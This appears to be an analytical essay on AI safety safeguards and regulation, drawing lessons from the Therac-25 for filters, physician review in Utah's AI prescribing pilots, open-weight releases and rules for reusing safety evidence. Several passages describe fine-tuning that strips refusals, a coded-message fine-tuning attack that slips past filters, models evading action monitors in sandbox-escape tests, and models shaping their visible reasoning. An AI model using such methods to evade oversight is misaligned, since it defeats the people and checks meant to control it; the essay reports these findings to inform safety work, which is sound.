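For an AI model, the closest equivalents to an interlock are filters, human review, limits on what the model can access, and the model's own lack of ability. Lack of ability isn't strictly a safeguard, because it is part of the model's weights, but it can hide a fault just as well.

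A filter is usually a separate program that checks the user's request, the model's answer, or both. If it blocks dangerous answers, the developer can count them in a log. If it blocks requests, it hides how the model would have answered, and the log records only how often people ask. To find out, the developer has to put the blocked requests to the model with the filter off. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 without its production safeguards were useful for this reason.

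A model can lose its filters in ordinary ways. A customer may get the model from a supplier that doesn't run them, or turn one off because it keeps blocking legitimate work. A filter can also stay on but stop working, for example if its developer trained it on English conversations and it now has to check tool calls.

Limits on access are easier to understand. A model that can read a clinic's records but not change them can't delete one, however badly it behaves. The clinic may later let the model edit records to save staff time, without anyone thinking of this as a change to the model. Claude Mythos 5 could affect real people during AISI's cybersecurity exercise only because it had access to the real internet.

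Human review hides a model's fault when the reviewer corrects the output before anyone acts on it. This review can weaken as the workload grows, or as reviewers get used to approving, the way Therac-25 operators got used to pressing "P". It can also end on a schedule, as Utah is now trying.

### Withdrawing the physicians in Utah

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes how physician oversight decreases in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

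If no patient is harmed in the first stage, that is little evidence that the AI is safe on its own, because the physicians would have stopped its bad prescriptions. It is also weak evidence that the AI and the physicians are safe together, since by the rule of three, seeing no harm in 100 patients is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 3%.

The same 100 patients are much better evidence if someone counts the physicians' corrections. A physician who changes a prescription knows what was wrong with it and can write it down, whereas the Therac-20's blown fuses came with no explanation. If the physicians look carefully and find no serious error, the resulting limit applies to the AI alone:

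| Stage | What the physicians do | Upper limit on the AI's serious errors if they find none |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve each prescription before it goes out | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Review each decision afterwards | About 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After that | Check a sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

A limit of 3% is still loose. If 10,000 people later used the app without a physician, as many as 300 of them could get a seriously wrong prescription.

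Nolla expects some disagreement. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports the company's own figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Four disagreements among the first 100 patients would be consistent with a long-run disagreement rate of about 1% to 10%. Many of the disagreements could be trivial, such as a preference for a different cream.

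The state therefore sets two conditions for loosening review, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any "hard stops". A hard stop is a rule that blocks the prescription or passes the patient to a physician, for example because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. The second condition matters more for safety, but only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If five of the patients were pregnant and the AI caught all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such cases.

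Corrections also show only the errors that physicians notice. According to the state's account, two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage (press reports mention one), and comparing their reviews makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. In an invented example, one physician flags eight bad prescriptions and the other flags six, including four of the same ones. The second physician caught half of the first one's eight, so they probably caught about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 12. Together the physicians found ten, so about two got through. This works only if the two tend to miss different errors. If a rash doesn't show in the photograph, both will miss it, and the true number will be higher than the estimate.

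In an older Utah pilot, which already has some results, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions from a list of about 190 medicines. Under the plan described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards.

Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per medicine. A heart failure drug could therefore have lost its reviewer because renewals of blood pressure pills had gone well. The Utah Office of AI Policy has since changed the agreement so that each group has to reach 250 by itself. It also took two drugs off the list.

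Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. But state data include 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. A count of injured patients would have missed these cases. There were 2,317 requests from January to September, so the 13 make up at least 0.6% of the renewals reviewed. If the physicians reviewed only the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the share is more than 2%.

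The severity of the errors also matters. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, says that every disagreement gets a further review and a risk score. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the pilot the company had given the disagreements it reported ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The office thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

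The letter was a reply to 11 members of the licensing board, who had asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, arguing that the program was already operating safely because a licensed physician still reviewed every refill. That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it can't justify the later phases, which remove that physician. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objects that renewing a prescription often takes individual judgement, such as noticing that a blood test is overdue.

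Once physicians review prescriptions only afterwards, they no longer act as an interlock, since the patient may already be using the medicine. This is probably tolerable for an acne cream, because a patient can stop using it the next day. Later review would have been useless against a Therac-25 overdose, which the machine delivered in under a second.

Auditing a sample is much better at catching common errors than rare ones. For Nolla's last stage, the state requires a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions. If the service issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, an audit of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one.

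Even so, Utah is being far more careful than AECL was. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and triggers a return to full physician review, whereas the Therac-25 stayed in use for months while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts of a plan. Nolla's AI can also choose only from preapproved topical treatments. That limit remains after full physician review ends, so ending the review exposes patients to fewer kinds of harm than it otherwise would.

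### When anyone can download the weights

A developer that offers a model through its own service can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead (an open-weight release), people can run the model on their own computers without these protections. The model will still refuse some requests, because that behavior is in the weights, but Qi and colleagues showed that training it on ten examples can remove most of these refusals.

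OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment must include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI took the role of an attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

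The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short in both fields of "High" capability, the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but on most of the biology tests OpenAI found another open model that scored about as well. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

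This is close to the test that AECL never ran. OpenAI left out the filters, assumed that an attacker could train the refusals away, and measured what remained. The result should carry over to modified copies of gpt-oss much better than a refusal rate would. Most of the model card's other results describe the models as OpenAI released them, so they may not hold for a modified copy.

The study covers only two fields, though, and doesn't address harms such as fraud or harassment. OpenAI used its own training tools, which few attackers could match in 2025, but methods improve and the weights will still be available when they do. A future attacker could also connect the model to better tools than the browser in the study.

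The comparison with other open models is the weakest part of the case for release. It shows that one release changes little, given what is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, each can add a little to what the last one released, and the total can become large even though no single release looks important.

Nor can anyone recall the weights. AECL could fit new interlocks because there were only eleven Therac-25s and it knew where they were.

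People also merge several downloaded models into one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research on this practice by Hammoud and colleagues, who found in 2024 that merging can pass on one model's poor safety training along with its skills. A customer who merges a well-tested model with another could therefore lose the safety that the tests had shown, even without fine-tuning.

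### Inability as a protection

OpenAI's case for gpt-oss relied on what the model couldn't do. This kind of protection works whether or not the user is honest, and every copy of the weights has it. Inability is also easier to test for than good intentions, although a test can understate a model's ability if the testers prompt it badly or the model performs below its best.

A model's inability can hide bad behaviour that would matter in a more capable model. If a model can't break into a computer network, its clean record doesn't show whether it would if it could. Failed attempts are informative in the same way as blown fuses, so developers should count them. However, a model may be too weak even to make an attempt that developers could count.

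AECL had to decide to leave out the Therac-25's interlocks, but a model's inability to cause harm can end without anyone deciding to remove that protection. It can end when the developer builds a better model, or when a customer supplies what the model lacked, such as a document, a tool or some extra training.

This affects how one reads safety assessments of the most capable models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) described as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also meant the assessment to apply to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic thus stated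 in advance how far it expected its evidence to carry over.

By August 2026 Anthropic's rating had risen to "low". The 186-page report behind that rating describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about it, explains that the report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, of which misalignment in high-stakes settings is the most formally worked out.

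METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

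METR and Anthropic agree that the risk is low, but METR's reason, that the model is too limited to do serious harm, makes the rating much less durable. Each improvement in capability reduces the safety margin, whereas safeguards might keep the risk low even for a more capable model, provided they still worked on it. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding flaws in software, and has rated its risk as low too. That may well be right, but METR's agreement in October is not evidence for it. Someone would have to show again that the new model is still too limited to do serious harm, or that something else would now stop it.

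### Reasoning that reviewers can no longer rely on

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or a monitoring program can read this reasoning and may notice a harmful plan before the model acts on it. A record of safe use under such monitoring depends on the model writing out its reasoning and on that reasoning being informative.

In its December 2026 report on monitoring, AISI found that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to monitor models. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it, and they are better than earlier models at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. Developers could instead monitor only a model's actions, but when AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded this kind of monitoring more often. AISI concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace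 visible reasoning.

This protection can weaken without anyone switching it off. The monitor keeps reporting that it has found nothing, whether the model is behaving well or its written reasoning has stopped reflecting what it does. The ion chambers at Tyler failed in a similar way when they gave a reassuringly low reading.

Testers can check for this by planting known cases of bad behaviour and counting how many the monitor catches, then repeating the test with each new model. Hospitals could test physicians the same way by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue.

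### Protections that fail together

Arguably, none of these protections is like an interlock. The Therac-20's interlock circuits were separate from its program and reacted to the beam itself, so a programming error couldn't disable them. Protections around an AI model are often software, like the model itself, and sometimes they are other language models, so a single cause may defeat several at once.

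Suppose a request has to get past the model's own refusals, an input filter and an output filter, and each misses 1% of dangerous cases. If the three fail independently, one dangerous case in a million gets through. But suppose that some cases, a share c, defeat all three, and that each layer misses a share r of the rest. The share that gets through is then

c + (1 − c) × r³

If half of each layer's misses are the shared ones, c is 0.5%. About one dangerous case in 200 then gets through, 5,000 times as many as the independent calculation predicts, even though each layer alone performs exactly as before. (These rates are invented.)

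Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that shared weaknesses of this kind exist. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on examples that each looked harmless but together taught it to answer coded harmful requests in the same code. Neither inspecting the training data nor running ordinary safety tests revealed the attack, and filters on inputs and outputs couldn't decode the messages.

Protections can also fail together without an attacker. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine, who note that Doctronic's public materials don't show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes. They write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A reviewing physician who gets only the same form lacks the same data. So the AI and the physician could both approve a renewal that a blood test would have ruled out, without triggering the escalation rules, and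 the high rate of agreement between the AI and the physician would hide the problem.

The objection is therefore right that a developer can't rely on a failure rate calculated by multiplying the rates of several layers, since the layers may not fail independently. But hardware protections can fail together too, and AECL may have made the same mistake when it claimed a 100,000-fold improvement.

Most of the objection also doesn't apply to certain protections for AI. Nolla's system can't prescribe isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes birth defects, because oral drugs are not among its options. This protection works without anyone having to recognise a dangerous request, so a coded message or a misleading photograph can't get around it. Running a program without an internet connection, or giving the model read-only access to a database, offers the same kind of protection.

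Such limits work only against harms that someone can describe in advance as forbidden actions. They suit a prescribing system with a short list of drugs much better than a chatbot, whose answers may themselves be harmful. Chatbot developers have to rely mostly on filters and refusals. They can learn how often both fail at once only by testing them together on the same difficult cases.

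## Rules for relying on earlier safety evidence

Retesting everything after every change would take a lot of time and money, so regulators and developers have rules for when earlier evidence is enough. The Therac-25 went on sale in the United States under one of these rules.

### Substantial equivalence

Leveson and Turner report that the FDA required only a pre-market notification for the Therac-25. In this procedure, now usually called the 510(k) pathway, a manufacturer has to establish that its device is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market, known as the predicate. If the manufacturer can't, the FDA requires pre-market approval, a fuller review.

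This makes sense for a new syringe that differs from the old one only in the shape of its plunger, but deciding which differences matter is difficult. Leveson and Turner don't name the Therac-25's predicate, but accelerators traditionally had hardware interlocks, so the older machine probably had protection that the Therac-25 lacked.

A device cleared this way can become the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up. If each device may be riskier than its predicate by a small amount δ, the tenth generation can be 10δ riskier than the original even though every comparison was fair. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* looks for this buildup in the ancestry of the Da Vinci Si, a surgical robot with so many predicates that an ordinary family tree was too unwieldy to draw.

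### Recalled devices and their descendants

A device approved on the basis of an earlier one may inherit its faults. US regulations allow a manufacturer to use a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the most serious kind. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021 and identified predicates for 127 of them. Of those 127, 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

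That figure alone is hard to interpret because the study selected devices that had already failed. A comparison with matched devices is more informative. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) found a smaller effect in 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 11.4% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled, but fewer than 1% of devices were in that group. The two results are hard to compare directly because the larger study included Class II recalls.

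Neither study shows that the predicates caused the later recalls. Other explanations could be that some types of device are riskier than others, or that a careless manufacturer built both the old device and the new one. But even without knowing the cause, a regulator has reason to examine a product more closely if its manufacturer has shown that it is equivalent to one with a serious defect.

A ban on recalled predicates would probably not have affected the Therac-25, though. If its predicate was the Therac-20, that machine's fault was masked, so there was no known reason to recall it in 1982.

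### How AI devices use this route

Almost all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) pathway. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 168 devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, of which 159 used the 510(k) pathway. The other nine went through De Novo review, which is for new types of device with no suitable predicate. The median 510(k) review took 151 days and the median De Novo review took 372, so manufacturers have good reason to find a predicate.

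About a third of the predicates contained no machine learning. A conventional program and a trained model that do the same job may fail on different patients, so the older program's record is weak evidence about the model. A predicate's intended use can also differ from the new device's. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, which covers intensive care, describes three products whose predicates were meant for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

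The 510(k) pathway doesn't require manufacturers to test a device on patients before clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports recalls for 60 of 950 AI devices. Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

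Later work makes this link look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and found that 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But after adjusting for other characteristics, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and both estimates were very uncertain. Much of the raw difference may come from the type of product, since devices that combined software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone.

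Ren and colleagues also found that the most common type of problem reported for the recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. Twelve of the 31 devices with such reports were recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. Comparing two devices' specifications is unlikely to reveal these failed safety assumptions about users.

Fuller review before sale also has limits. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices that had gone through pre-market approval. Most characteristics of the devices and their supporting studies had no significant association with later recalls. The researchers concluded that monitoring after sale is essential.

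### Approving changes in advance

Developers can improve an AI device by retraining it on new data, but if every update needs a new submission, many will leave the model as it is. To address this, the FDA lets manufacturers describe their intended updates in a predetermined change control plan when they first apply. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates later without applying again.

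According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the FDA's final guidance of August 2025 asks for a plan that describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their effects. The plan does not cover new intended uses or let the manufacturer replace the model however it likes.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* shows how this works for Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used to train it. The developers also compared it with the previous version to confirm that it was not materially worse for any subgroup of patients.

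Using the original targets prevents the drift that can occur between predicates. Suppose a plan allowed each version to be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before. After five updates, a model that began at 90% could be down to 80% without ever breaking the rule. With a fixed minimum of 88%, it could never fall below that, however many updates there were. (These figures are invented.)

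A plan also requires the manufacturer to choose its tests before it knows the results, so it can't later pick the ones the new model passes. But a plan covers only the changes and harms that somebody thought of. This is less of a problem for a program that produces one diagnosis than for a general chatbot, where training on one task can change behaviour on unrelated ones, so a plan for a chatbot would need much broader tests.

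Few manufacturers were using these plans in 2024, when Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 authorizations. European law similarly allows for planned changes. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a "substantial modification" of an AI system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, unless the provider defined the change in advance. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the reform would also add change control plans to the EU's medical device rules, but only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

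### When a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. It covers "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms that come with advanced capabilities. Developers who follow it must always assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It would not normally cover bad medical advice to a single patient.

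A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. It has to do this separately for each risk, so the old evidence might count for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The steps are roughly these:

1. Choose a reference model. It must have completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter came out.
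2. Check that enough is known about it, including its capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a developer's own models. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.
3. Look for new ways in which the risk could arise. If the new model makes a materially different scenario foreseeable, the comparison fails.
4. Run quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the old one on any of them, apart from a negligible margin or a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
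5. Consider any other known differences, including weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.
6. Leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and justify the whole comparison in a report to the EU's AI Office.

Step 4 is stricter than substantial equivalence, and most new flagship models will fail it because they are more capable than their predecessors. The rule is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model. Step 5 addresses AECL's mistake, since a missing safeguard counts as a difference even if the model itself is unchanged.

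A successful comparison mainly reduces outside scrutiny. The developer must still run its own evaluations, but it no longer has to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. If the model passes for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. These exemptions save effort, but they remove the people most likely to notice if the developer has misjudged how similar the models are.

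Another weakness of the first step is that a model released before the chapter came out can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment. The developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable, but a developer may meet this condition because it hasn't looked hard for those risks. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

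The chapter also covers changes to a model already on sale. The developer must say in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case for safety. It must update its report if one of them occurs, or if something else seriously undermines the case, such as further training, new tools, a new use or a serious incident. If the developer's own deliberate change undermines the case, it must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change.

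### Who has to reassess a modified model

These duties apply to the model's provider, and a customer who fine-tunes the model doesn't automatically become its provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with exactly that many, the modifier's threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have used far less than a third of the original computing power. The threshold is easy to apply, but the amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety changed.

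The code partly makes up for this by requiring the original developer's safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks. But a customer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, even by training it on harmless data, and this rule does not require the customer to test for that. Other parts of the Act may apply to the finished product.

Developers have also used increases in computing power as a trigger for new evaluations. In its December 2023 safety framework, OpenAI planned to run them whenever "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

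All three companies have since revised their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its fixed multiple with a judgement about whether a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that its existing safeguards don't address. Such deployments can include releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The fixed multiple would miss both, because the model's training hasn't changed. But outsiders can check a number more easily than a company's judgement of what is plausible.

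A developer can also judge whether earlier safety evidence applies by how the new model performs, as Anthropic did when it compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 on biological weapons. This is safer than assuming two models are alike because they have similar names or training methods.

### Listing what the evidence depends on

A safety case starts with the main claim that a system is safe enough for a given use. That claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence. If the assumptions behind each piece of evidence are written down, an engineer can work out which pieces a change affects.

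Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. Its safety case might look like this (the details are invented):

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely gives dangerous advice | No dangerous answers to 3,000 typical questions | Same weights; questions in English; no tools |
| The filter catches most dangerous answers | It caught 95 of 100 planted ones | Filter switched on; dangerous answers resemble the planted ones |
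| A pharmacist catches most of the rest | She caught 18 of 20 planted ones | No more than 50 answers a day to review |

A piece of evidence carries over if the change affects none of the assumptions behind it. If the clinic triples the number of patients, only the pharmacist's result lapses. If it starts answering in Spanish, the first result lapses, and probably the other two as well, because the planted answers were in English.

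When evidence lapses, the claim it supported may still be true, but the clinic needs new evidence for it. The pharmacist may be just as careful with 150 answers a day, but somebody has to check. That could take an afternoon, and the rest of the case stays in place.

Fine-tuning is harder because nobody can say exactly which behaviours it affects. The cautious approach is to treat every result that depends on the weights being unchanged as no longer valid. The filter's test results can mostly still be relied on, unless the fine-tuned model produces a different kind of dangerous answer.

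The EU chapter's requirement to state when a safety justification would no longer hold is a simple version of this. There was also a precedent in the Therac-25's day. Leveson and Turner describe the risk reports that the US Air Force required from contractors who built its space systems. These reports identified hazards and operating limits and covered earlier failures in systems with similar hardware. The contractor had to update the report if a later change to the system's design or operation affected safety.

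The method fails if the list omits an important assumption, as it probably would have omitted the format of an AI agent's tool descriptions. Some tests are therefore worth repeating even when no listed assumption has changed, especially those that are easy to run.

### Retesting or arguing similarity

A regulator could require full retesting after every change, or it could let developers argue that a changed system is similar enough to the old one. The FDA favoured retesting after the Tyler accidents, and in December 1986 it told AECL to repeat rigorous tests each time it modified the software. AECL had not intended to do this.

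Whether this is worth the expense depends partly on how much more it would catch. Let w be the probability that a change has made a system seriously dangerous. Let s be the probability that an argument from similarity misses this, and t the probability that full retesting misses it. If the resulting harm would cost L and full retesting costs K more than the argument, retesting pays for itself when

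w × (s − t) × L > K

Suppose, using invented figures, that w is 2%, s is 50%, t is 20% and K is €1 million. Retesting is then worthwhile if L, the cost of the harm, is more than about €167 million. That supports full retesting for risks such as biological weapons, where L could be enormous, and a lighter check for a chatbot that might offer the wrong refund.

Retesting is also a waste of money if the tests can't detect the danger, because t is then about as large as s, and the left side of the formula is close to zero however large L is. AECL could have repeated its tests many times and still missed the fault behind the Tyler accidents, because it appeared only when the operator typed quickly.

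Automatic tests of AI models cost little to repeat, so most of the expense is expert work. Under the EU chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Only seven weeks, or 35 business days, separated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Evaluators can work on several tests at once and begin before training ends, but a developer that releases models this quickly will be under pressure to shorten the work or argue that it isn't needed.

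Delaying a fix can also cause harm. AECL's corrective plan was still unfinished when the second Yakima patient received his overdose. A rule that delays repairs as much as new features can leave people using the more dangerous version. The EU chapter handles this fairly well because it requires a reassessment when something undermines the case for safety, which a purely protective change normally wouldn't do.

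Repeating a test is also of little use if nobody reads the results. In 1987 AECL sent the FDA test data on its correction of the Tyler fault. An FDA reviewer noticed that the data appeared to show the correction didn't work. A technician had filled in the form wrongly, and AECL had sent it without noticing the mistake.

Developers should probably repeat the automatic tests after every change to the model, its tools or its safeguards. They can reserve the slow expert work for changes that affect a listed assumption or change the automatic test results, and for the risks with the worst consequences. They can still argue from similarity to the earlier system, but they have to start with new measurements.

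### The Therac-25 under each rule

| Rule | Would it have stopped the Therac-25? |
|---|---|
| Substantial equivalence | No; the machine went on sale under it |
| Substantial equivalence with no recalled predicates | Probably not |
| Change control plan for the Therac-20 | Not by itself |
| EU test for "similarly safe or safer" models | It would probably have led to a full assessment |
| Full retesting | Probably not, if the tests were like AECL's |
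| Safety case with listed assumptions | Probably, if an outsider reviewed it |

Some of these rules are for AI, so applying them to a radiation machine is speculative. A change control plan for the Therac-20 would hardly have covered a new machine with fewer interlocks. AECL would have had to make a new submission for the Therac-25, which would then have gone through the same review it passed in reality.

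AECL would have had trouble with step 5 of the EU's test, because it knew it had left out interlocks, and a reasonable engineer could foresee that this might increase the risk. The Therac-25's beam was also more powerful than the Therac-20's, which might have counted against AECL in step 4. But the developer makes this comparison itself. AECL had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, so it might well have declared the new machine similarly safe.

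Even if AECL had accepted that a full assessment was necessary, testing alone might have found nothing, because both known faults depended on precise timing. The assessment would also have had to examine the design.

A safety case had a better chance because it didn't require anyone to know about either fault. The case for the Therac-20 would have had to list the protective circuits among the things that kept a concentrated beam from reaching a patient. The Therac-25 lacked those circuits, so that part of the argument would no longer have applied, and AECL would have had to show that the software could do the same job. AECL could have offered its four-in-a-billion figure, so someone outside the company needed the authority to reject it.

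In a 1986 newsletter for Therac-25 users, the Kennestone physicist asked whether the machine's safety relied too much on software interlocks. A report from the Ontario Cancer Institute suggested that an independent panel analyse the safety of every new type of accelerator before hospitals used it. Such a panel could have put the physicist's question to AECL in 1982, when the company could still have added hardware interlocks before hospitals treated anyone with the machine.
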